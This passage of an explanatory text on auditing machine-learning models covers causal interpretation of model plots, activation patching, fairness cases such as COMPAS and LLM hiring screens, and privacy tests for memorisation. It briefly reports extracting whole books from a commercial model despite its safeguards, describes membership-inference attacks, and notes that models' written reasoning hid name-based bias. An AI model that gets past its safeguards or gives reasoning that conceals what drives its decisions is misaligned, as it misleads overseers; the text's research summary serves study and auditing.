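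In some circumstances a model's logic does reveal an effect in the world. A partial dependence plot, as described earlier, sets one feature to the same value for everybody and averages the model's outputs. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this calculation has the same formula as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

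$$E[Y \mid do(X=x)] = \sum_{z} E[Y \mid X=x, Z=z]\,P(Z=z)$$

The left side is the average outcome if someone set X to x in every case. The right side takes the average outcome among cases that already have X = x, separately for each combination z of the other features, and weights each average by how common that combination is in the whole population. A good predictive model estimates those separate averages, so the plot estimates the right side.

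The two sides are equal only if Z satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion. A back door is a path that connects X and Y through something that influences X, usually a common cause of both. For example, heavy industry may pollute the air in a suburb and lower house prices there with its noise. To satisfy the criterion, Z must block every back door and contain nothing that X affects.

Including more features doesn't guarantee the first part. Suppose a school admits pupils who are good at either sport or mathematics. Within the school, the athletes will tend to be worse at mathematics, even if the two talents are unrelated in the town. Holding a common effect fixed can likewise create a link between its causes, and so open a closed back door.

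Zhao and Hastie try this on data from 506 areas around Boston to estimate the effect of air pollution on house prices. They assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other recorded features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that these features block every back door. On those assumptions, the plots from three black-box models suggest that prices barely respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration is fairly high, and then drop. One plot looks odd just before the drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is an effect of pollution or of an unrecorded common cause. They recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses, then testing these with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed study.

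Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, show what can happen when a feature does affect the others. In their simulation, parents' income P raises school funding F, and both influence graduates' starting salary S. Leaving out random noise, the equations are

$$F = 2P^3, \qquad S = F - P^2$$

If income rises from 1 to 1.5, funding rises from 2 to 6.75 and salary from 1 to 4.5. If someone held funding at 2 while income rose, salary would fall to −0.25. Both results are correct, but only the first includes the effect of the change in funding. A partial dependence plot holds the other features at their recorded values, so it can show only the fall. For one black box in the simulation, predicted salary rose with income even when funding stayed fixed, presumably because income and funding rise together so closely that the model had few examples to separate them.

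Loftus and colleagues propose that the analyst supply a causal diagram of the features, so that raising income in the plot also raises funding. The plot still describes the model's output, not actual salaries, and it will be wrong if the diagram is wrong.

A model automatically meets one of the hardest conditions for causal inference. Zhao observes that no hidden common cause can distort the result, because the model's output depends only on its inputs. But a causal diagram may still be necessary. Suppose a lender's model uses only the debt ratio. Whether an applicant's income affects the decision depends on whether a higher income would lead her to pay down her debt, and the model doesn't contain that information.

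Meeting the back-door criterion might not have helped the hospital either. Under existing practice, asthma may have caused a lower risk of death, because it led doctors to act sooner. But the hospital needed to know the effect of sending patients home, and the dataset had no feature for that.

### Experiments inside a network

Changing an input can show that it affects the output, but not how the network uses it. With white-box access, researchers can also experiment on the steps between input and output. In activation patching, they copy some activations from one run of the network into another and see how the output changes.

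*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91. The model may compute whether to carry a one from the units column to the tens column. Researchers run it on 18 plus 11, where there is nothing to carry, and save the activations that they think contain this information. They then run the first sum again, replacing the original activations with the saved ones, which is called patching. If they chose the right activations, the model will not carry the one and will answer 81. Patching tests whether changing the activations changes the answer, while a probe could show only that they contain information about carrying.

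Researchers often want to make the larger claim that the network carries out a particular algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction makes this claim precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the theory with a task that psychologists have used with infants and chimpanzees. The task uses two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

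To claim that a network implements this algorithm, a researcher has to identify the activations that correspond to each step and translate their values into "same" or "different". The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here N_i is the network after the intervention, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm A, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. If a researcher patches in activations that stand for "first pair: same", the network should give the same answer as the algorithm does when the researcher overwrites its first step with "same". In practice, researchers try many such swaps and report the share in which the network and the algorithm agree.

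In a network that Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand, two units compare the first pair. One holds the first object's value minus the second's, the other holds the reverse, and negative results become zero. The two units are equal exactly when the objects match. In a network that had learned the task through training, researchers could not match the algorithm's steps to any sets of individual units. They succeeded after they rotated the space of activations, describing the same activations along new axes that each mix many units. A program can search for a suitable rotation by adjusting it until the swaps work.

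### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network can get a perfect score on these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute it. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer by different steps. The network had only two middle layers of three units each, so the team could search it exhaustively. They tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all, in different parts of the network. They also found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each.

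The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. One would expect this richer task to rule out more explanations than XOR, which has only four possible inputs (apart from noise) to test them on. The team argues that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large language models has to show why.

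Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that researchers can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task if they may use any reversible translation between the two, however complicated. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output. A complicated enough translation can then run the algorithm itself, by recovering the input from the activations, calculating the algorithm's answer, and setting new activations that make the network give that answer.

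The team also did this in practice with language models, giving them sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible translation, the swaps agreed with an algorithm for this task 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the score reflected the translation and not the network. With a rotation, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model.

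One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view, under which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Other researchers have used it to defend the search for rotations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise accepts that an algorithm can match a network in more than one way, and uses simplified representations to compare networks. This view suits an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the model reached a decision for an acceptable reason, if only one of two equally good explanations contains such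 a reason.

Another response is to limit which translations are allowed. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the underlying worry before modern neural networks existed, arguing that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations are allowed, and argue that generalisation and prediction should guide the choice. They also noted in 2025 that nobody had found a step in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues concede that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that a translation learned from some inputs will work on others. But the perfect scores in their experiments came from held-out examples, so an ordinary test of generalisation may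 not be enough.

A 2026 paper by Sutter and colleagues shows that limiting the translations to simple ones doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose one direction in a model's activations separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear translation can connect the two even if the model never does. The team trained such a translation, and swapping in a female subject then pushed the model towards "The woman next to the counter are", although the model doesn't base verb number on gender in normal use.

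They found the same thing in a case that researchers had taken seriously. Rotations had failed to locate the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that is almost perfect at two-digit addition. A slightly more flexible translation located it using two dimensions of the activations. When the team deleted those dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random dimensions made no difference. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need those two dimensions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

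A plain patching result holds despite these problems. If copying certain activations changes the model's answer from 91 to 81, then those activations can control the answer. Researchers need other checks, such as deleting the activations, to learn whether the model uses them that way when nobody interferes.

### Prediction without the underlying law

Even a correct and unique account of a network's steps would not answer Doshi-Velez and Kim's question, because the steps may predict the data well without matching the process that produced the data. One way to investigate is to give the network a task it can solve only by using the underlying rule. Networks sometimes succeed at such tasks. For example, Geiger and colleagues report that, with suitable inputs, networks can learn to compare pairs of objects and then compare objects that were not in their training data.

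Suppose researchers train a network on simulated orbits until it predicts planets' positions accurately. The simulation uses Newton's law of gravity, so a network that had learned the law should need only a little more training to predict the force on a planet. If the forces it predicts after that training don't follow Newton's law, the network has probably learned rules of thumb that work for positions but not for forces.

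Predicting positions accurately would not be enough to show that the network had learned the law. Kepler could predict the paths of the planets decades before Newton explained them. Kepler's methods are enough to predict where Mars will be next month, but working out what would happen if the Sun lost half its mass requires Newton's explanation.

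## Checking a model for unfair treatment

Causes also matter when a model treats groups of people differently. Suppose a lender's model refuses 30% of women and 20% of men. Anyone with a list of the decisions and the applicants' sex can calculate those figures without seeing the model, but can't tell from them why the gap exists. The model may use sex directly or something correlated with it, such as part-time work, or the women who applied may have had more debt. Most people would judge these cases differently, so an investigator who finds a gap also has to explain it.

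With black-box access, an investigator can sometimes do so by changing a single detail of an application, without any look inside.

### Two fairness criteria

Two formal definitions of fairness are central to the dispute over COMPAS, the US courts' reoffending score. Write H for a high score, R for reoffending and G for the defendant's group. Equal false positive rates require that, among people who do not reoffend, the same share of each group gets a high score:

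$$P(H \mid \text{not } R,\, G=a) = P(H \mid \text{not } R,\, G=b)$$

Predictive parity requires that, among people with a high score, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend:

$$P(R \mid H,\, G=a) = P(R \mid H,\, G=b)$$

Both sound like minimum requirements, but they can conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates. Take two groups of 1,000 people. In group a, 500 people reoffend, and in group b, 400 do. The score catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the high scorers in each group reoffend, so it has predictive parity. In group a, 300 reoffenders and 200 other people get high scores. Those 200 are 40% of the people in the group who don't reoffend. In group b, the numbers are 240 and 160, and the 160 are only 27% of those who don't reoffend. In general,

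$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders who get high scores. If v and t are the same in both groups and p is not, the false positive rates have to differ (unless every high scorer reoffends). A developer could equalise them by catching a smaller share of the reoffenders in group a, but that is unequal treatment of another kind. Someone has to decide which errors matter more.

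### A proxy at St George's

From 1982, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how a member of staff, Geoffrey Franglen, studied the selection panel's grading and adjusted the program until its results had a correlation of 90% to 95% with the panel's. The aim was to save work and make the grading more consistent. But the panel had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, so the program did too. According to the editorial, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race alone.

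The national application form didn't ask about race. The school inferred it from surname and place of birth, which served as proxy variables. Collier (2020), the lecturer who exposed the program, adds in a first-hand account, *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, that the screen included a question about ethnicity. So the program received a race code that no applicant had supplied.

A model that learns from examples can make the same inference without anyone writing it down. Suppose a school has 1,800 white applicants and 200 equally qualified minority applicants, and its panel interviews 28% of the white applicants and 10% of the minority applicants. Of the minority applicants, 180 were born abroad, as were 90 of the white ones. A model trained on the panel's decisions is given each person's birthplace and nothing else related to ethnicity. It learns that the panel interviewed 16% of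 people born abroad and 28% of everyone else. If it selects people at those rates, it will interview 17% of minority applicants and 27% of white ones. That gap of 10 percentage points is more than half of the panel's 18-point gap, and the 90 white applicants born abroad are now less likely to be interviewed too.

Adding surnames would probably preserve more of the bias. The Independent later reported a study of medical schools in which having a European surname was a better predictor of getting a place than ethnic origin.

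Collier exposed the program with an experiment that needed only black-box access. In November 1986 he found an administrator, William Evans, processing applications, and asked him to enter the same applicant twice, first as male and Caucasian and then as female and non-Caucasian. The score went from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. Because Collier changed race and sex together, the scores don't show how much each one mattered, but Evans told him race counted for much more.

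People at the school could have inspected the program all along. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. Lowry and Macpherson report that many of the staff didn't know what the program contained, and that those who knew didn't report the bias. Being able to read a model's rules does little for fairness if the people who read them share the prejudice or keep quiet about it.

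The share of minority students was misleading too. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than many of its rivals. It's hard to judge fairness from those shares without knowing how many minority students applied, and nobody could find out because the form didn't record race. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that found the school guilty of discrimination, therefore recommended adding a question about race. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School*, a written answer in Parliament, records that the school accepted that the allegations were proven and changed its procedures.

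### COMPAS and the missing formula

Outsiders who studied COMPAS had less to work with than Collier, because they couldn't enter a defendant's details and watch the score change. ProPublica used Florida's open-records laws to obtain past scores from Broward County, then looked up who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk and gives these results:

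| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with a higher-risk score among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a low-risk score among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Share arrested again among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the unequal errors that the score was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica, Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that the score was unbiased because it sorted Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, so a score with predictive parity was likely to have unequal false positive rates. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, also concluded that the journalists had failed to show racial bias.

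*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error inflates the last row of the table. It barely affects the first row, which covers only people who were not arrested again, so the finding that started the dispute still holds after the correction.

These figures can be calculated without the formula, but it is harder to explain why Black defendants got higher scores. ProPublica used a regression to compare people of similar age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. But the journalists had to guess how the score treats age. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe had given them only the basics of the formula and called the specific calculations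 proprietary.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that the guess was wrong. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which the score falls by a fixed amount with each year of age. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, would lie on a straight line. In the Broward data they lie on a curve. In the 2018 version of the paper, Rudin and colleagues estimate that the general score falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after 50.

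ProPublica's regression put everyone between 25 and 45 in one age band. By these estimates, a 26-year-old scores about 0.7 points higher than an otherwise identical 44-year-old, but the regression treats their ages as the same. Age and race are correlated in the data, so its estimated effect of race may include some of the effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the score. Adding each defendant's race to their models reduced the error by 3% at most. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. This doesn't rule out a further dependence on race, because the error fell slightly in all eight of their comparisons and they lacked the answers to the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. One item asks how hard it is to find a job above the minimum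 wage, which they call a direct proxy for socioeconomic status. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score, so items like this could matter a lot. They acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers could check their hypotheses.

They also found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's criterion. Unequal error rates therefore aren't enough to show that a score uses race, or even a proxy for race that most people would object to.

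Northpointe responded that its published equation was an informal description, and that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues point out that the people COMPAS scores don't have this access. One of them, Glenn Rodríguez, was refused parole after someone entered incorrect information on his form. He couldn't show that the error had affected his score, so he couldn't get the decision changed. With the formula, he could have corrected the entry and recalculated his score. An approximate explanation from the company would have been a poor substitute, because fairwashing is easy.

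Even the number of inputs was disputed. Critics often gave it as 137, the number of items the company collects. equivant, formerly Northpointe, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items are not predictors in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26.

Publishing the formula would settle how COMPAS treats age and whether a particular score was miscalculated. People would still need data on defendants to learn which answers act as proxies for race, and would have to decide whether a question about the job market belongs in a bail decision.

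### Hiring decisions by language models

Employers have begun to screen applicants with language models, which have no short formula to publish. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such models with a method that researchers had long used on human employers. They submitted the same CV under names that suggested different races or genders and compared how often the model recommended an interview. Only the names differed, so a consistent gap had to come from them. The method also avoids the difficulty with COMPAS's two criteria, because it doesn't require knowing which candidates would have done the job well.

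Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate nearly eliminated such gaps. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with short prompts. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They kept the anti-bias instructions in every test and averaged the results over four versions of those instructions.

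With the short prompts, the gap between Black and white candidates was at most about two percentage points in the four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding details about Meta raised the gap from 2 to 11 points in one of these models, Mistral Small 24B. The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap in any test was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The language about diversity from Meta's careers page was a possible cause, but removing it made little difference.

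It was hard to predict which prompts would produce a gap. When the commercial models had to reason in writing before they answered, the gap with Meta's details disappeared, but telling them to take only the top 10% brought it back. An employer therefore could not have relied on a test with a short prompt. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

Someone who read the model's written reasoning one applicant at a time would have had no grounds to suspect bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no justification that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases either.

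Removing names from the CVs would not have solved the problem. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymous CVs that listed membership of a college's alumni network. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white and in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also suggest other things, such as prestige, so this test is less clear-cut than the one with names.

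### Editing race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks next tried to remove the bias by changing the activations of the four open-weight models. Networks often represent a concept as a direction in their activations, and an activation's projection is its position along that direction. The edit moves every activation to the same neutral position along the directions for race and gender. At each layer of the network, it works as follows:

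1. Run the model on made-up scenarios about people of two groups, for example Black and white people, and calculate the average activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, so that a large difference in a number that always fluctuates doesn't dominate. Then shrink or stretch the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
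3. Calculate the projection of each group's average onto u, and take the midpoint b.
4. While the model processes a CV, replace each activation v with

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. Their average activations are (3, 5) for one group and (−1, 5) for the other, and the two numbers usually vary by 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (4, 0). Dividing each entry by its usual variation gives (2, 0), and rescaling that to length 1 gives u = (1, 0). The projections of the group averages onto u are 3 and −1, so the midpoint is 1.

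If a CV produces the activation (2.5, 7), its projection is 2.5. The edit subtracts 1.5 along u and leaves (1, 7). If the same CV under another name produces (−2, 7), the edit adds 3 and again leaves (1, 7). The rest of the network now receives the same activation for both names, and the second number, which might represent work experience, is unchanged.

A simpler edit would set every projection to zero. In the example, zero is much closer to one group's average than the other's, so the network might treat everyone as a member of that group. In preliminary tests, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers when projections were set to zero, so Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint.

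The edit brought every gap below 2.5 percentage points, and typically below 1. It also worked on the CVs with college affiliations, although the directions came from a different dataset in which names signalled race. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one, which was the smallest of the four models.

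Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing outputs and used interpretability to correct it. They found gaps in the commercial models without access to their activations, and they confirmed that the edit worked by comparing interview rates again. An employer who rents a commercial model can run the same test but normally can't apply the edit. The study covered only two races and two genders, and its prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use.

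### Racial associations in clinical notes

Medicine is a harder case, because race is correlated with some conditions that a doctor needs to consider. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained a probe on the autoencoders' features to predict whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes mentioned race, so the probe had to rely mostly on other clues.

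In both models, the most predictive feature responded strongly to phrases such as "African American", and also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Nobody had to suspect these associations in advance to find them. But the existing feature labels could be misleading. One feature labelled as being about vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes, so Ahsan and Wallace had to generate new descriptions from clinical text.

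To find out whether the race feature affected the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace increased its activation and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations cited race. These results probably overstate the feature's effect in normal use, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention partly by how many "yes" answers it produced.

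Setting the smaller model's race feature to zero helped with a simple task, inventing a patient with cocaine abuse. The model made 88% of these patients Black by default, 64% when instructed to avoid stereotypes, and 46% with the feature set to zero.

The results reversed on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models real hospital notes, or scenarios about pain treatment, and changed only the patient's stated race. This shifted the models' preference between "yes" and "no" in all five comparisons. Setting seven to nine race-related features to zero did not change the gap between races in three comparisons and slightly reduced it in two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four, though it overcorrected in the one about cocaine.

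This seems to contradict the hiring study, where instructions failed and an edit worked, but the edits were quite different. Karvonen and Marks changed a direction at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace removed a few dictionary entries at one layer (trying five layers didn't help). The subject may matter too, since a CV can be judged without any concept related to race, while a note about high blood pressure in pregnancy involves a condition that is more common among Black women. The two studies share no task, so we can't tell from them which difference was responsible.

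### Other routes for the same information

After either edit, a network may still recover the same information, because the applicant's name stays in the text and later layers could work out the person's race again. Karvonen and Marks reduce this risk by applying the edit at every layer and to every token. The test with colleges is also some evidence against this concern, because an edit built from names blocked most of the effect of a different clue.

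But the edit does not guarantee that the information is gone. Belrose and colleagues had shown that no linear classifier can recover a group from a network's activations if the groups' average activations are identical. The hiring edit does not generally make them identical, because the scaling in the second step tilts the direction. Suppose the averages in the example had been (3, 5) and (−1, 4), so that the groups also differed slightly on the second number. After the same edit, the averages would still differ by 0.4 on the first number and 0.8 on the second, and a later layer could use that difference. Even with identical averages, a network might recover the group from a non-linear pattern.

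Experiments on whether a network uses what remains have had mixed results. Karvonen and Marks cite work by Nguyen and Tan, who erased a set of race-related directions from two smaller models. The edit removed only about half of the bias and carried over poorly to prompts with a different format. An edit that works for one employer's prompt therefore needs retesting on matched CVs when the prompt changes.

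Further training could also let race influence the edited model's decisions again. Caruana warned against deleting asthma from the pneumonia data before training because the model could learn the same pattern from other features. The hiring edit avoids this at first because the model's parameters are already fixed and can't adjust to what was removed. But if a company then trained the edited model on its own biased hiring decisions, training would reward the model for using any remaining clues to race.

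Removing all trace of race from a model may not be desirable in medicine. If the model represents race partly through its concepts of particular diseases, this would also remove medical knowledge. Ahsan and Wallace add that a tool for inspecting a model loses much of its value if people still have to work out whether an active clinical concept is a proxy for race.

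## Checking what a model knows about people

A model may contain or infer personal information other than a patient's race. Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot on its patients' notes and offers it to the public. The chatbot may have memorised some notes closely enough to reproduce them. It may infer sensitive traits from harmless remarks, for example that a user who asks about nausea and folic acid is pregnant. It may also use what it infers, perhaps by giving her different advice. Each possibility needs its own check, because a model can infer a pregnancy without memorising anyone's notes or changing its advice.

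Doshi-Velez and Kim define privacy as the protection of sensitive information in the data. This definition covers memorisation but not inference or use. For memorisation, there is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't require understanding the model.

### Differential privacy

Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, so that the same data can lead to different models. M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible models,

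$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The number ε limits how far one person's data can shift the probabilities, and δ is a tiny allowance on top.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a certain patient's notes were in the chatbot's training data or not. If ε is 1 (and we ignore δ), studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72. The person can therefore become at most 2.72/3.72, or 73%, confident that the notes were there. Someone who started at 1% could reach only 2.7%. The limit holds whatever else the person knows and however much computing power they have, but it weakens quickly as ε grows:

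| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest confidence from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | about 3,000 times | 99.97% |

To train a neural network this way, software calculates the change that each training example would make to the parameters and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes, adds random noise, and updates the model with the result. The size limit prevents any single example from changing the model much, and the noise hides whether a particular example was in the training data.

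The guarantee covers only what depends on a person's own data. If the chatbot learns from other patients' notes that nausea and folic acid suggest pregnancy, it can infer that a user is pregnant even if it was never trained on that user's notes.

### Why few large models have this guarantee

The main obstacle is lost performance. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced Google's one-billion-parameter language model, then the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. It answered 11% of the questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. The team judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

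VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, but that limit covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. A document could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For someone described in seven copies, the limit on how much the odds can change rises from a factor of 7.4 to e^14, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee offers that person almost no protection.

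Private training also seems to make models less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) took an older model, GPT-J, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles it had not seen. When it then wrote articles on recent AI topics, an automatic check supported 37.7% of its claims after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so the model trained at ε = 8, which allows a 3,000-fold change in the odds, had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact has to recur several times before a privately trained model learns it. The privacy guarantee is meant to have roughly this effect, but the models made false statements in place of the facts they hadn't learned, instead of leaving them out.

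A compromise that needs less computation is to train a model normally on a large collection of text, then apply differential privacy only to further training on private data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with a model that completes programmers' code. This protects the private code, but the model may already have memorised personal details from its original training data. People therefore have to test most large models for memorisation.

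### Extraction and membership tests

An extraction test gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) defines a passage as memorised if the model, given the first k tokens, reproduces the next k exactly. The VaultGemma team ran such a test on about a million passages, prompting with 50 tokens and checking the next 50. They detected memorisation in every ordinary version of Gemma but none in VaultGemma.

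A text is recoverable if a prompt gets the model to output it, but one failed prompt doesn't rule that out, because another might work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got entire books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in some cases, despite its safeguards.

A membership test tries to establish whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if all the data came from an HIV clinic. A model may predict a record well only because the text is easy for any model to predict. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that the stronger tests therefore compare the model with a reference model. If only the model under test predicts the record well, it has probably memorised it.

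In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to see how well membership tests can work. For six sizes of model that saw each training example once, the test's AUC (here, the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random other one) was between 0.55 and 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Training a model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Success at membership tests did not correlate with success at extraction, so a model that passes one kind of test may fail the other.

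Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 with tests that needed much less compute. Hayes and colleagues point out that those studies compared training text with text written after the model's training ended. The tests may have been detecting the date of the text, a shortcut similar to using the metal token that revealed the hospital in chest X-rays.

A weak test can also make a model look safe. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) describe a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records, it will flag about one by chance even if the model leaks nothing. A few more flags would not stand out, so the test could miss a leak that affects several people in every thousand. They want anyone who relies on such a test to first find its detection limit by trying it on cases where the answer is known, as makers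 of medical tests do.

### Looking for memorised text inside a network

With white-box access, researchers can try to find where a network stores a passage. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the Pythia models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. At points throughout training, they estimated how much each part of the network improved or worsened its predictions of a memorised passage. The lower layers, which process the text first, contributed most. They could remove the memorised passages from the finished model by changing a small set of influential parameters, mostly in those layers.

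They also found that a passage usually had to occur many times before a model memorised it, because training on other text kept undoing what the model had learned of it. A few passages that occurred five times or fewer were memorised because other text hardly interfered with them. These findings rest on 32 passages of each kind per model, and the team could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computers, which suggests that an exact match is a fragile definition of memorisation.

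Other researchers have found memorised text elsewhere in the network. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews work in which turning off parts of the highest layers also reduced memorisation. It concludes that a network doesn't store a paragraph at a single point. Many words in the prompt each trigger part of the memory, and the model fills in the rest using its general language ability. If so, it may be hard to remove a passage completely without damaging that ability.

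Turning off a neuron (a unit in the network) to suppress a memorised passage also removes what that neuron contributes to unrelated text. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tried to limit this damage by editing neurons instead. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by how active the neuron is, to the network's running result. They altered this vector so that it no longer favoured the next word of the memorised passage, and tried to leave its effect on other words unchanged. With at most five such edits per passage, they could still recover 24% of 634 passages from the model OLMo-7B when they sampled 21 continuations of each. The closest earlier method left 32% recoverable and used about 75 times as many edits.

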